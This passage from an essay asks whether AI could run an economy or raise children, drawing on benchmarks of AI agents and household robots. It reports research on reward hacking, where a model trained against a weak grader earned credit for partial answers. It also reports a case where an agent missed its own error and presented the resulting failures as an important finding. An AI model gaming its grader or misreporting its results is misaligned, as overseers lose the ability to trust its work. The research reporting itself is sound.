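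In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that open-ended questions produce vague grading rubrics. If a developer narrows a question carelessly, the rubric may refer to invented facts that no grader can verify, so every answer fails and the model learns nothing. They address this by rewriting the question as a specific scenario. "How should parents discipline a child?" might become a question about what to do in the five minutes after a three-year-old bites another child at nursery. A grader can mark an answer to that question, but the mark doesn't show whether the child will still bite people a year later.

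Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when the score is flawed. They trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong AI grader, and had three leading AI models from different companies check the grading. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria the grader had newly credited the model with meeting and counted how many of those credits all three checkers rejected.

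| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed within 15–21% | stayed within 19–28% |

The weak grader kept raising the model's score after its answers had stopped improving by the checkers' standard. On a separate medical test, the model had lost a quarter of its gains by the end of training. Many of the answers the grader wrongly credited met only part of a criterion. If a criterion said that a carer should comfort a crying child and find out what is wrong, such a grader might accept an answer that mentioned only comfort.

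A better grader clearly reduced the problem, but it could not make up for a rubric that left out something important. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's when they did not. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The judges were AI models, though the three checkers agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. The trained model was small and old by 2026 standards. Larger versions of it showed the same pattern with the weak grader on medical questions, but newer models might behave differently.

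*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues the opposite, that this training is robust to errors in the rewards. Both papers could be right, because random grading mistakes might average out over thousands of answers, while a grader that always misses the same thing teaches the model to leave it out.

This matters for premise 1 because a clear score can still measure the wrong thing. In Go, the score is the goal, so a program that raises its score is playing better. A child's test results and a country's output are only signs of what people want, and a machine trained to raise them could become extremely good at that without achieving what people want. The premise avoids this problem if "clear score" means one that captures the whole goal, but few general tasks have such a score.

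### Slow feedback and tacit knowledge

Scores for general tasks also tend to arrive late. Catalini and colleagues argue that people first took up AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code because they could check the results in seconds. As the work gets longer and the stakes rise, checking gets harder while the machine's work stays cheap. They warn that companies will then have a reason to use machines whose work nobody has checked. Their argument is a theoretical model, not a measurement, but it fits both running an economy and raising children. A parent can check a bedtime story in five minutes, but the effects of ten years of care take much longer to show.

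Using early signs, such as a child's vocabulary at three or next year's inflation, would shorten the wait, but these signs are often the sort of incomplete score that Mahmoud and colleagues' model learned to exploit. Using them also doesn't settle disagreements about what the result should be.

Another weakness of records is that people know more than they write down. A mother may recognise from a cry that her baby is tired and not in pain, without being able to explain how. A language model cannot read this tacit knowledge if it is missing from the text. Catalini and colleagues reply that experts are already turning their experience into training data, and that AI keeps extending what people can measure. They also suggest that much of human intuition may be the processing of data that nobody has yet learned to compress. That suggestion is speculative, but recordings could probably capture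 a good deal of what manuals leave out. AlphaGo Zero didn't need the tacit knowledge of Go masters, because it could rediscover much of it through practice. Tacit knowledge is therefore a serious problem mainly for tasks that machines cannot practise, such as raising a child.

### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now runs a company developing a rival approach, thinks language models will never reach human-like intelligence. Kahn reports two of his reasons. First, "language is easy" compared with the physical world, so systems that can pass the bar exam still haven't given us household robots. Second, language models lack a "world model", an internal model that predicts the effects of actions, and LeCun argues that a system cannot plan without one. A carer needs this kind of prediction to foresee that a one-year-old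 may grab a hot drink left on a low table.

Another objection, made by LeCun, is that errors build up as a language model produces longer outputs. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, cites this argument. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, the chance that all *n* steps are right is (1 − e)ⁿ, the same arithmetic as in Aguirre's example of a 20-step job.

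The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later step can repair one. But a model that writes a faulty program can run it, detect the failure and correct the code. The formula is therefore a poor guide to tasks where work can be checked along the way, and a better guide to those where mistakes stay hidden or do lasting harm. Child care includes many tasks of both kinds, such as cooking dinner, which a carer can redo, and watching a toddler near a pond, where a lapse can be fatal.

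Other researchers reject LeCun's wider conclusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind argues that simple next-word prediction, on a large enough scale, produces complex abilities that people recognise as understanding. Hassabis takes a middle position, and told an audience in Davos that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs".

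LeCun's objection, if correct, defeats only one argument for the conclusion. It gives little reason to doubt that machines can surpass humans by practising, or that some other kind of machine could do what language models cannot. His own company is trying to build world models from video. Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field aim for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, which is very close to the conclusion of the argument from games.

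### "No free lunch" and specialised humans

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorems show that no learning method beats all others on every problem, because all methods do equally well on unseen cases when every possible problem counts equally. Suppose a hidden rule labels three objects 0 or 1, and a learner has seen two of the labels. Half of the rules that fit those labels give the last object a 0 and half give it a 1, so any way of guessing is right half the time. A method can do better only if some rules are more likely than others and the method favours those.

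This rules out a machine that is best at everything imaginable, but the argument from games doesn't require one. A machine that runs an economy or raises children only has to do well in the real world, which has a great deal of regularity. The theorems also apply to human brains, yet people evidently do both. Hassabis accepts that any practical system must specialise to some extent.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a specialised system will usually beat a general one at its own task. They cite AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein shapes by concentrating on that problem. Training one system on many unlike tasks can make it worse at each of them. Teams of specialised systems might therefore do general tasks. This seems natural for an economy, which already runs on specialised people and firms. But someone raising a child has to notice when a bad school report, stomach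 aches and a new friend are connected, and it is unclear which specialised system would do that.

The same paper argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. Evolution shaped people for survival, so they find walking easy and chess hard. Even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, according to the paper. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with "universal" intelligence, and that it is amazing that people could invent chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that limited time, memory and attention restrict people to a tiny share of possible problems.

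Human specialisation seems to matter differently for raising children and running an economy, whichever side is right about the word "general". If humans are best at what their ancestors' survival depended on, raising children should be among their greatest strengths and one of the hardest tasks to beat them at. Evolution did not prepare humans to set interest rates for 300 million people, or to play chess, at which machines far surpass them. Chess may therefore be a better guide to running an economy than to raising a child.

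### Whether a machine could do whatever a brain does

The case for premise 3 is that a brain is a physical system, so another physical system could in principle do the same things. Hassabis bases his version on the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He says brains and today's large AI models are both approximate Turing machines, which could learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)".

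That condition makes the premise easier to accept but less useful. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and it can't raise a child. Hassabis's argument suggests that a suitable program exists, if what brains do is computable, but not that any training method would find it or that anyone could afford to run it. Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt the starting point, saying it is "far from an obvious fact" that brains are approximately Turing-complete, meaning able in principle to compute whatever a computer can.

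Some philosophers object that a machine might behave intelligently and still feel nothing. Goldfeder and colleagues set this objection aside because no test could settle it. Whether a machine has feelings hardly matters for running an economy, because people judge economic policy by its results. It could matter for a child if being loved by someone who feels love has effects that a perfect imitation would lack, or if the child later learned that the machine felt nothing and minded. Even then, a machine might be able to do a parent's work, though a child might need more than that.

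### The weakest premise

Premise 2 is the most doubtful of the three. Even some critics of today's AI support the other two. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that systems with well-defined objectives can surpass people through self-play, and they recommend aiming for a machine that can learn to exceed humans at every human task, which implies that they think it possible. The experts disagree mainly about what machines can learn when there is no exact simulator, no agreed result and no chance to repeat.

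It is more doubtful that success at chess and Go carries over to raising children than to running an economy. Much economic work consists of tasks with quick and fairly clear results, such as forecasting next month's sales or routing a delivery, and machines can practise these even if nobody can practise running a whole economy. Raising children also involves such tasks, like teaching fractions or treating a fever, but they make up less of the job, and the results parents care about most appear late and may be impossible to measure.

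None of this proves premise 2 false. Language models may apply what they learn from checkable problems to uncheckable ones, as people who have studied mathematics sometimes reason better about other things. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes early evidence that training on checkable problems together with rubric-scored open questions works better than training on either alone. But that work tested models on questions and answers. It would be stronger evidence if a machine did well at long, varied jobs that nobody had turned into training exercises.

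## How well AI systems do ordinary paid work

In 2026 several groups tested AI systems on long, varied jobs. The best systems were improving quickly, but they usually failed to finish a whole job to a professional standard. They completed about one freelance project in six and one professional assignment in four. By September, a newer model could solve nearly every problem in one of the hardest mathematics tests ever written.

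The systems in these tests were AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. All the work is done at a computer, so the tests don't show whether a machine could do physical childcare, such as bathing a baby. The results are more relevant to running an economy, which depends on millions of people doing jobs like these.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is probably the best of the tests, because it uses real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the developers gathered 550 projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept the 240 that were complete and of professional quality. Each has a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work a paid professional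 delivered. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, sound editing and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Three evaluators vote on each result, and Scale Labs reports that they agree 94.4% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

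When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) introduced its test of AI agents on freelance projects, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts Fable 5 at 16.1%. Scale Labs gives no margin of error, but with 240 projects, chance could move a score of 15.8% by about five points either way. The scores predate stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra.

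Part of the rise came from a better setup for the agents. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each result as a demanding client would, and the agent doing the project revised its work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the models themselves improved, although a client would care only about the finished work.

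Even a 15.8% success rate may not save clients money. If every project used Fable 5's full $150 budget, each acceptable result would cost about $950. The actual cost was probably lower, because the developers chose a limit that most projects would not reach. But the client would also have to find the one good result in six, which takes time and some expertise.

The early agents failed in fairly basic ways. Scale Labs found that about 46% of failed projects were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had technical problems such as corrupt files, and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one picture to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way. The agents did best at sound effects, logos, written reports and finding data.

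The newer agents' mistakes are sometimes harder to see. One project asked for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. Fable 5 did better on this project, on an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and on a new design for an engagement ring, but the Center for AI Safety judged none of those three results acceptable as finished work.

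The index leaves out physical work, jobs that require dealing directly with clients (such as tutoring), and jobs whose results take a long time to appear. Raising a child involves all three, so the automation rate for child care could be much lower than these scores suggest. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress and reviews other groups' tests, labels the index "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

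### Office tasks and research

Epoch also tested whether AI could do the work of Epoch's own employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Researchers gave six leading models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. Each got one attempt per task and no human help.

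*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with work that met an average of 65% of the items on the rubrics Epoch would use to assess an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. None of the work reached that standard, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of it if an employee had submitted it.

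The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments. Given many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 still designed a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

The test's eleven tasks all come from one research institute and are a small and unusual sample of office work. The researchers also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Leaving it out probably lowered the average score. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and still none met Epoch's standard for employees.

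A test from the University of California, Berkeley, covers a wider range of jobs. Yiyou Sun, one of its developers, said they wanted to check predictions that AI agents would surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. They collected assignments from working professionals, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that the agents completed about one in four. This appears to be the test called Agents' Last Exam, on which GPT-5.5 came first with 24.0% and Fable 5 third with 22.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Fable 5 had more than twice GPT-5.5's automation rate on freelance projects, so the choice of tasks affects which model looks better.

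OpenAI's own figures are higher. In November 2026 it claimed that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*). The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs (watching a model's training for problems) but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a trained model). OpenAI was measuring its own product on its own work. It also says that humans are still central to AI development, and Owen (2026) answers "No" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from another Epoch test.

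Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

### Why mathematics scores are so much higher

FrontierMath, also from Epoch, is a set of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level, and the newsletter Latent Space gives 97.6%. The model met only 65% of the requirements for Epoch's office tasks.

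| Test | Best score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% (Fable 5) | Projects at least as good as a professional's |
| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0% (GPT-5.5) | Assignments passed |
| OpenAI's research tasks | 46% (OpenAI's agents) | Two-to-four-hour tasks completed without help |
| Epoch's office tasks | 65% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | Rubric items met |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) | Problems solved |

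The scores differ partly because Epoch gives partial credit and the Remote Labor Index gives none. By the stricter standard, the 65% in the table would be zero, because no model produced work that Epoch would accept as it stood. Models may also get their partial credit for the easier items, so 65% of the rubric doesn't mean 65% of the effort. News reports can make this confusing. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the new Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, but that lead is in partial credit, not in the share of assignments passed.

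The value of partly correct work depends on the job. A programmer can save hours by starting from code that is two-thirds right. A legal brief that cites an invented court case may be worse than no brief. One legal test that IBTimes UK describes gives a score of zero for any material factual error.

Missing context is another reason for the gap. A mathematics problem contains what is needed to solve it, apart from general knowledge of mathematics, but a client's brief leaves out much of what the client wants. An experienced designer fills this in from earlier jobs or by asking. The agents on the Remote Labor Index could not ask. Epoch's models had the background of a new employee, but a new employee also gets corrections and learns from colleagues over several months. Neither test shows whether the AI systems would have asked the right questions.

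Ordinary work is also much harder to grade. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human scores on older models. On newer models the AI judge was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it could not use professional software well enough to inspect the work. To notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake, for example, a judge had to open the 3D model and look at its shape. This also makes it harder to train models on such work, because a developer who used this judge in training would reward a good deal of unacceptable work, as in the experiments with weak graders by Mahmoud and colleagues.

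Models can do very long jobs when they can check their own progress, so length alone does not explain the gap. Anthropic says that its model Fable 5.2 spent eight days building a prototype operating system, coordinating more than 1,000 subordinate agents. The system started up on a laptop and had windows, a login screen and an installer, though this was a single demonstration. An agent can run an operating system's code at every stage to see whether it works, but it has no such test for whether a chart is too cluttered.

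### Small errors in long jobs

LeCun's formula for the way errors build up also shows how much an agent gains by catching its own mistakes. Suppose a job has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Without any corrections, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. Now suppose the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting error, so the chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If it repairs only half of them, the chance is about 61%. Better error detection can therefore help as much as better work on each step, which may be why the critic agent improved results on the Remote Labor Index.

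In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It missed the error and reported the failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

Success at a game can depend heavily on how much room there is to recover from mistakes. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs of the card-based strategy game Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty, but only 17% at the hardest, where mistakes are harder to recover from. The best model wins 20% at the hardest difficulty, while top human players win an estimated 85%, so machines can still trail people even in a game with fixed rules and a clear result.

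METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses task length to measure progress. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The curve has roughly this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may finish in minutes or run for much longer.

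This measure is less reliable for the strongest models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at no less than 16 hours and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs enough tasks that are too long for the model. If the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks available, the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

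Employers usually need more than a 50% chance of success. The best 80% horizon that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in spring 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes, at most about a fifth of the best 50% horizon at around that time. The gap would be smaller if a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, since its 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). A likely explanation is that some tasks are hard for the model at any length, while others are easy.

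The freelance projects support this explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that models did not succeed less often on projects that took professionals longer, and may have succeeded slightly more often. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly, but current models cannot do it well. Models can produce in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours. METR's horizons therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to software work but a poor one to work in general. A person can explain fractions or calm a frightened child in ten minutes, but those times are almost no help in predicting whether a machine could do either.

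### What companies have gained

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued in October 2026 that company accounts do not show that AI agents are already cheap and reliable replacements for employees, at least outside the technology industry. He found that profit margins and revenue per worker were flat in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, when he excluded its seven technology giants. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes his view that most large companies now see spending on AI as a cost that reduces their profits. Slok thinks AI has trouble with business judgement, which depends on context, trust and unwritten rules.

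Slok's evidence makes a large, general rise in profits unlikely so far, but it is a weaker guide to what AI can do. Companies may still be reorganising their work, or competition may be forcing them to pass their savings on to customers. A company could also gain a lot in one department without much effect on its total profits. Slok's figures exclude the seven technology giants, and he acknowledges that start-ups with venture capital are spending increasing amounts on AI.

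Near-daily use of AI has also more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day. Some employers evidently expect a return on such spending, but the spending isn't evidence that they have received one.

The freelance market offers more direct evidence, because clients can easily stop hiring. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, and price became a better one. Clients seem to have replaced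 some human work with AI, or at least to have become less willing to pay extra for expertise.

OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, *Work at the Frontier*, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from that conclusion. It does not contradict the UCLA study, because demand can fall for routine writing while rising for people who can build or supervise AI systems.

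Hong and colleagues suggest a reason why better models have had so little effect on the economy. If a model's work meets 65% of the requirements, an employee still has to find and fix the rest, which may take as long as doing the whole task. The model saves much more time once it can finish the task without supervision, as happened with Epoch's basic charts. On this view, steady improvement in AI could suddenly change particular jobs.

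In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management professor Ethan Mollick writes that AI is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He says "almost" because its abilities are still uneven. He also notes that this standard excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is just one task among many.

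## How well embodied robots do physical and household work

Most of the jobs that Mollick's standard leaves out involve physical work, and so does much of raising a child. Robots can now drive taxis and pick items from warehouse shelves, but they are slow and unreliable at most housework. In a 2025 competition held in simulation, the winning team's software completed about 12% of the full-length household tasks.

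### Moravec's paradox

People can pick up a cup without thinking but struggle to multiply two seven-digit numbers. Computers have the opposite strengths. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University.

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary, like the one Goldfeder and colleagues give for why people find walking easy and chess hard. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (around 2008), he writes that the need to find food, escape predators and protect offspring made brains extremely good at recognising things and navigating, while arithmetic was irrelevant to survival.

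Moravec also estimated how powerful a computer would have to be to match a brain. Software needs about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and motion as well as the human retina does. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the part of the retina that does this, so he put the whole brain at roughly 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected robots to be vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish by 2010, and a freely moving machine to match human intellect by 2040.

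Robots can vacuum floors and deliver packages, but *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, found no robot that could take a rubbish bag out of an indoor bin, close it and carry it to an outdoor one. Computing power is probably no longer the main obstacle, since large AI chips already exceed 100 trillion simple operations a second. Moravec wrote that if robots with that much computing power still lacked some skill, researchers would have to look for an ability that brains have and computers lack. A shortage of training data could also explain the delay.

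The paradox has held up much better for handling objects than for seeing and moving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the robotaxi company Waymo was making about 450,000 driverless trips a week by late 2025. A humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human world record, according to The Rundown Robotics' *Humanoid smokes half-marathon record*. The previous year's winning robot took 2 hours and 40 minutes. Rivière and Denain explain that moving around requires less precision than handling objects, because a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass.

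The same contrast appears within single systems. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid by writing code. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that all nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that on RoboDojo, another simulated test, GPT-6 Astra could arrange number tiles to form the largest possible number but struggled with precise tasks such as putting tubes in a rack.

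### How robot models turn images into movements

Traditional factory robots repeat a fixed program, which stops working when their surroundings change. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which works in a loop:

1. The model receives camera images and an instruction such as "fold the t-shirt".
2. One part of the model, which has already learned from text and pictures on the web, interprets the scene and the instruction.
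3. Another part, which has learned from recordings of robots at work, produces the next short series of motor commands.
4. The robot moves, its cameras take new images, and the loop starts again.

The American start-up Physical Intelligence built its π0.7 model from a Google language model and a smaller "action expert" that generates the movements. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains that the company labels its training examples by quality and speed, which lets it also train on slow or failed attempts that developers might otherwise throw away.

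Such examples are valuable because robot data are scarce. Language models learn from billions of web pages that people wrote for other reasons, but hardly anyone records the forces and joint movements involved in washing up. Stanford HAI calls data the biggest constraint on robot models, since every example requires either a physical robot or a detailed simulation. To collect data, the Chinese company AgiBot has people operate about 100 humanoids by remote control for up to 17 hours a day. Physical Intelligence says that people cannot program physical skills directly because they do not understand them consciously. This is the problem of tacit knowledge again.

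A world-action model is designed to reduce the need for scarce robot data by first learning from video to predict what will happen next in a scene, for example that a pushed cup slides or a dropped towel crumples. It then needs robot data mainly to learn which motor commands produce the movements it predicts. In *mimic-video*, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues argue that VLA models learn mostly from still images, so they must learn physics from robot recordings alone. They claim that their video-based model needs only a tenth as much robot data.

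It is too early to say whether VLA models or world-action models are better. On a leaderboard of simulated tasks published by NVIDIA, the best VLA model succeeds 49.2% of the time and the best world-action model 46.2%. The top system uses a language model as an agent instead of either design, and succeeds 86.0% of the time. Some systems combine the two designs. As π0.7 works, for example, a small world model gives it pictures of what the next step should look like.

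### Speed and reliability in the PhAIL tests

*PhAIL*, the Physical AI Leaderboard (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), tested robot models on a real arm that moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Each of the 995 episodes had many items to move. In 396 of them, a person controlled the same arm and two-fingered gripper remotely (teleoperation). The other episodes used four publicly available models, all trained on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of work. The operator supervising the robot did not know which model was running.

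The main score combines speed and reliability by averaging the time per item, with a limit of 240 seconds for each. An item that the robot loses for good counts as the full 240. If a robot moves nine items in 10 seconds each and drops the tenth item out of reach, its average is (9 × 10 + 240) / 10 = 33 seconds. The robot's relative throughput is the person's average time divided by the robot's, calculated for each type of object and then averaged.

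| Controller | Average time per item | Relative throughput | Episodes with a safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by remote control | 10.5 s | 100% | not given |
| OpenPI π0.5 | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 4.2% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 18.6% |

Even the best models were about seven times slower than the person. ACT ranked third of the four on relative throughput but was the most likely to beat the person's time on an item, because it had both more quick successes and more very slow attempts.

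A future robot might be faster than a person but less reliable. Suppose it completes three tasks a minute and succeeds in 70% of its attempts, while a person completes two a minute and succeeds in 95%. The robot then fails about 77 times an hour and the person about six.

Whether the faster robot is better depends on how much harm its failures do. If a failure just leaves a spoon in the bin and the robot can try again, three successes a minute are better than two. If every failure breaks a plate, the slower human is the better choice. Near a child, some failures, such as dropping a baby during a bath, are so serious that speed cannot make up for them, even if they happen only once in a thousand baths.

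It is also hard to prove that a robot is safe enough. Suppose a carer may make no more than one dangerous mistake in 100,000 decisions, the rate used earlier as an example. To be 95% confident that a robot met this standard, its makers would have to observe about 300,000 decisions with no dangerous mistakes. Arkhangelskiy looked at 13 recent papers on robot models and found that they typically reported only 10 to 20 trials of each task. A robot that succeeds in all 20 trials could still fail more than one time in ten.

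### Household tasks

Stanford HAI's 12% figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of 1,000 household activities based on surveys of what people want robots to do. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Past Events* describes the 2025 competition, in which teams attempted 50 full-length tasks after training on 10,000 remote-controlled demonstrations. According to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the winning team completed 12.4% of the tasks in the final test, and NVIDIA's team completed 11.4%. With partial credit, the winner scored about 26%. The bottom five of the 18 teams completed no tasks.

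Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) calls these "real household tasks", which is misleading because no physical robot took part. The results date from November 2025, and the organisers have since opened registration for BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026).

Task length probably explains much of the low score. On RLBench, a simulated test of short tasks such as picking up or stacking objects, the best method succeeds 89.4% of the time. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot correct mistakes would finish a 20-step job only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The winners' robot had particular trouble correcting mistakes. Robot Learning Collective's *Winning BEHAVIOR 1K Challenge* reports that the training data contained only successful demonstrations, so the robot never saw how to recover from an error.

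Rivière and Denain looked at what physical robots had done in homes and laboratories by February 2026:

| Task | Stage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | Less reliable with jeans and other difficult items |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot had done the whole job |
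| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Robots spilled water and poured it on leaves |
| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | No robot had taken the bag out of an indoor bin |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | No complete pasta dish or salad, except by specialised machines |

Robots do much better when the objects are alike. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding t-shirts and shorts, but 75% on harder items such as jeans. DYNA Robotics' robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a 99.4% success rate. The company's robot also folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. In warehouses, robots pick up thousands of kinds of objects with over 99% reliability, partly because companies can design the building around them.

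Rivière and Denain consider transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places, the main bottleneck for household robots, because homes change all the time and people who buy new pans don't want to retrain their robot. They think speed matters less, because a robot that folds laundry slowly while everyone is out still saves its owner time. Speed matters more in childcare, because a child needs a carer to react immediately.

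### Autonomous and remote-controlled robots

Videos of humanoids doing housework can be misleading because a person may be controlling the robot. Rivière and Denain say that NEO, a home robot from the Norwegian company 1X, does not appear to be acting autonomously in a demonstration where it waters plants. Such a video can show that the robot's arms and hands are good enough for the job, but not that its software is.

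Some robots do real work but still need human help. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots on campuses and in offices for over six months, and people took control in many unusual situations. Physical Intelligence says that its models pack real orders in customers' warehouses every day, and that people step in when a model has trouble. In April 2026, PhAIL's *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026) reported that the best model PhAIL had tested ran for an average of about four minutes between human assists.

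Occasional human help may be cheap in a warehouse, where one person can watch over several robots, but it is harder to arrange in a nursery. If a toddler starts to choke, someone has to notice and take control within seconds, so a person would need to watch almost constantly. The family would then have a remote human carer, who would be less able to help than one in the room.

### Prices, production and safety of home robots

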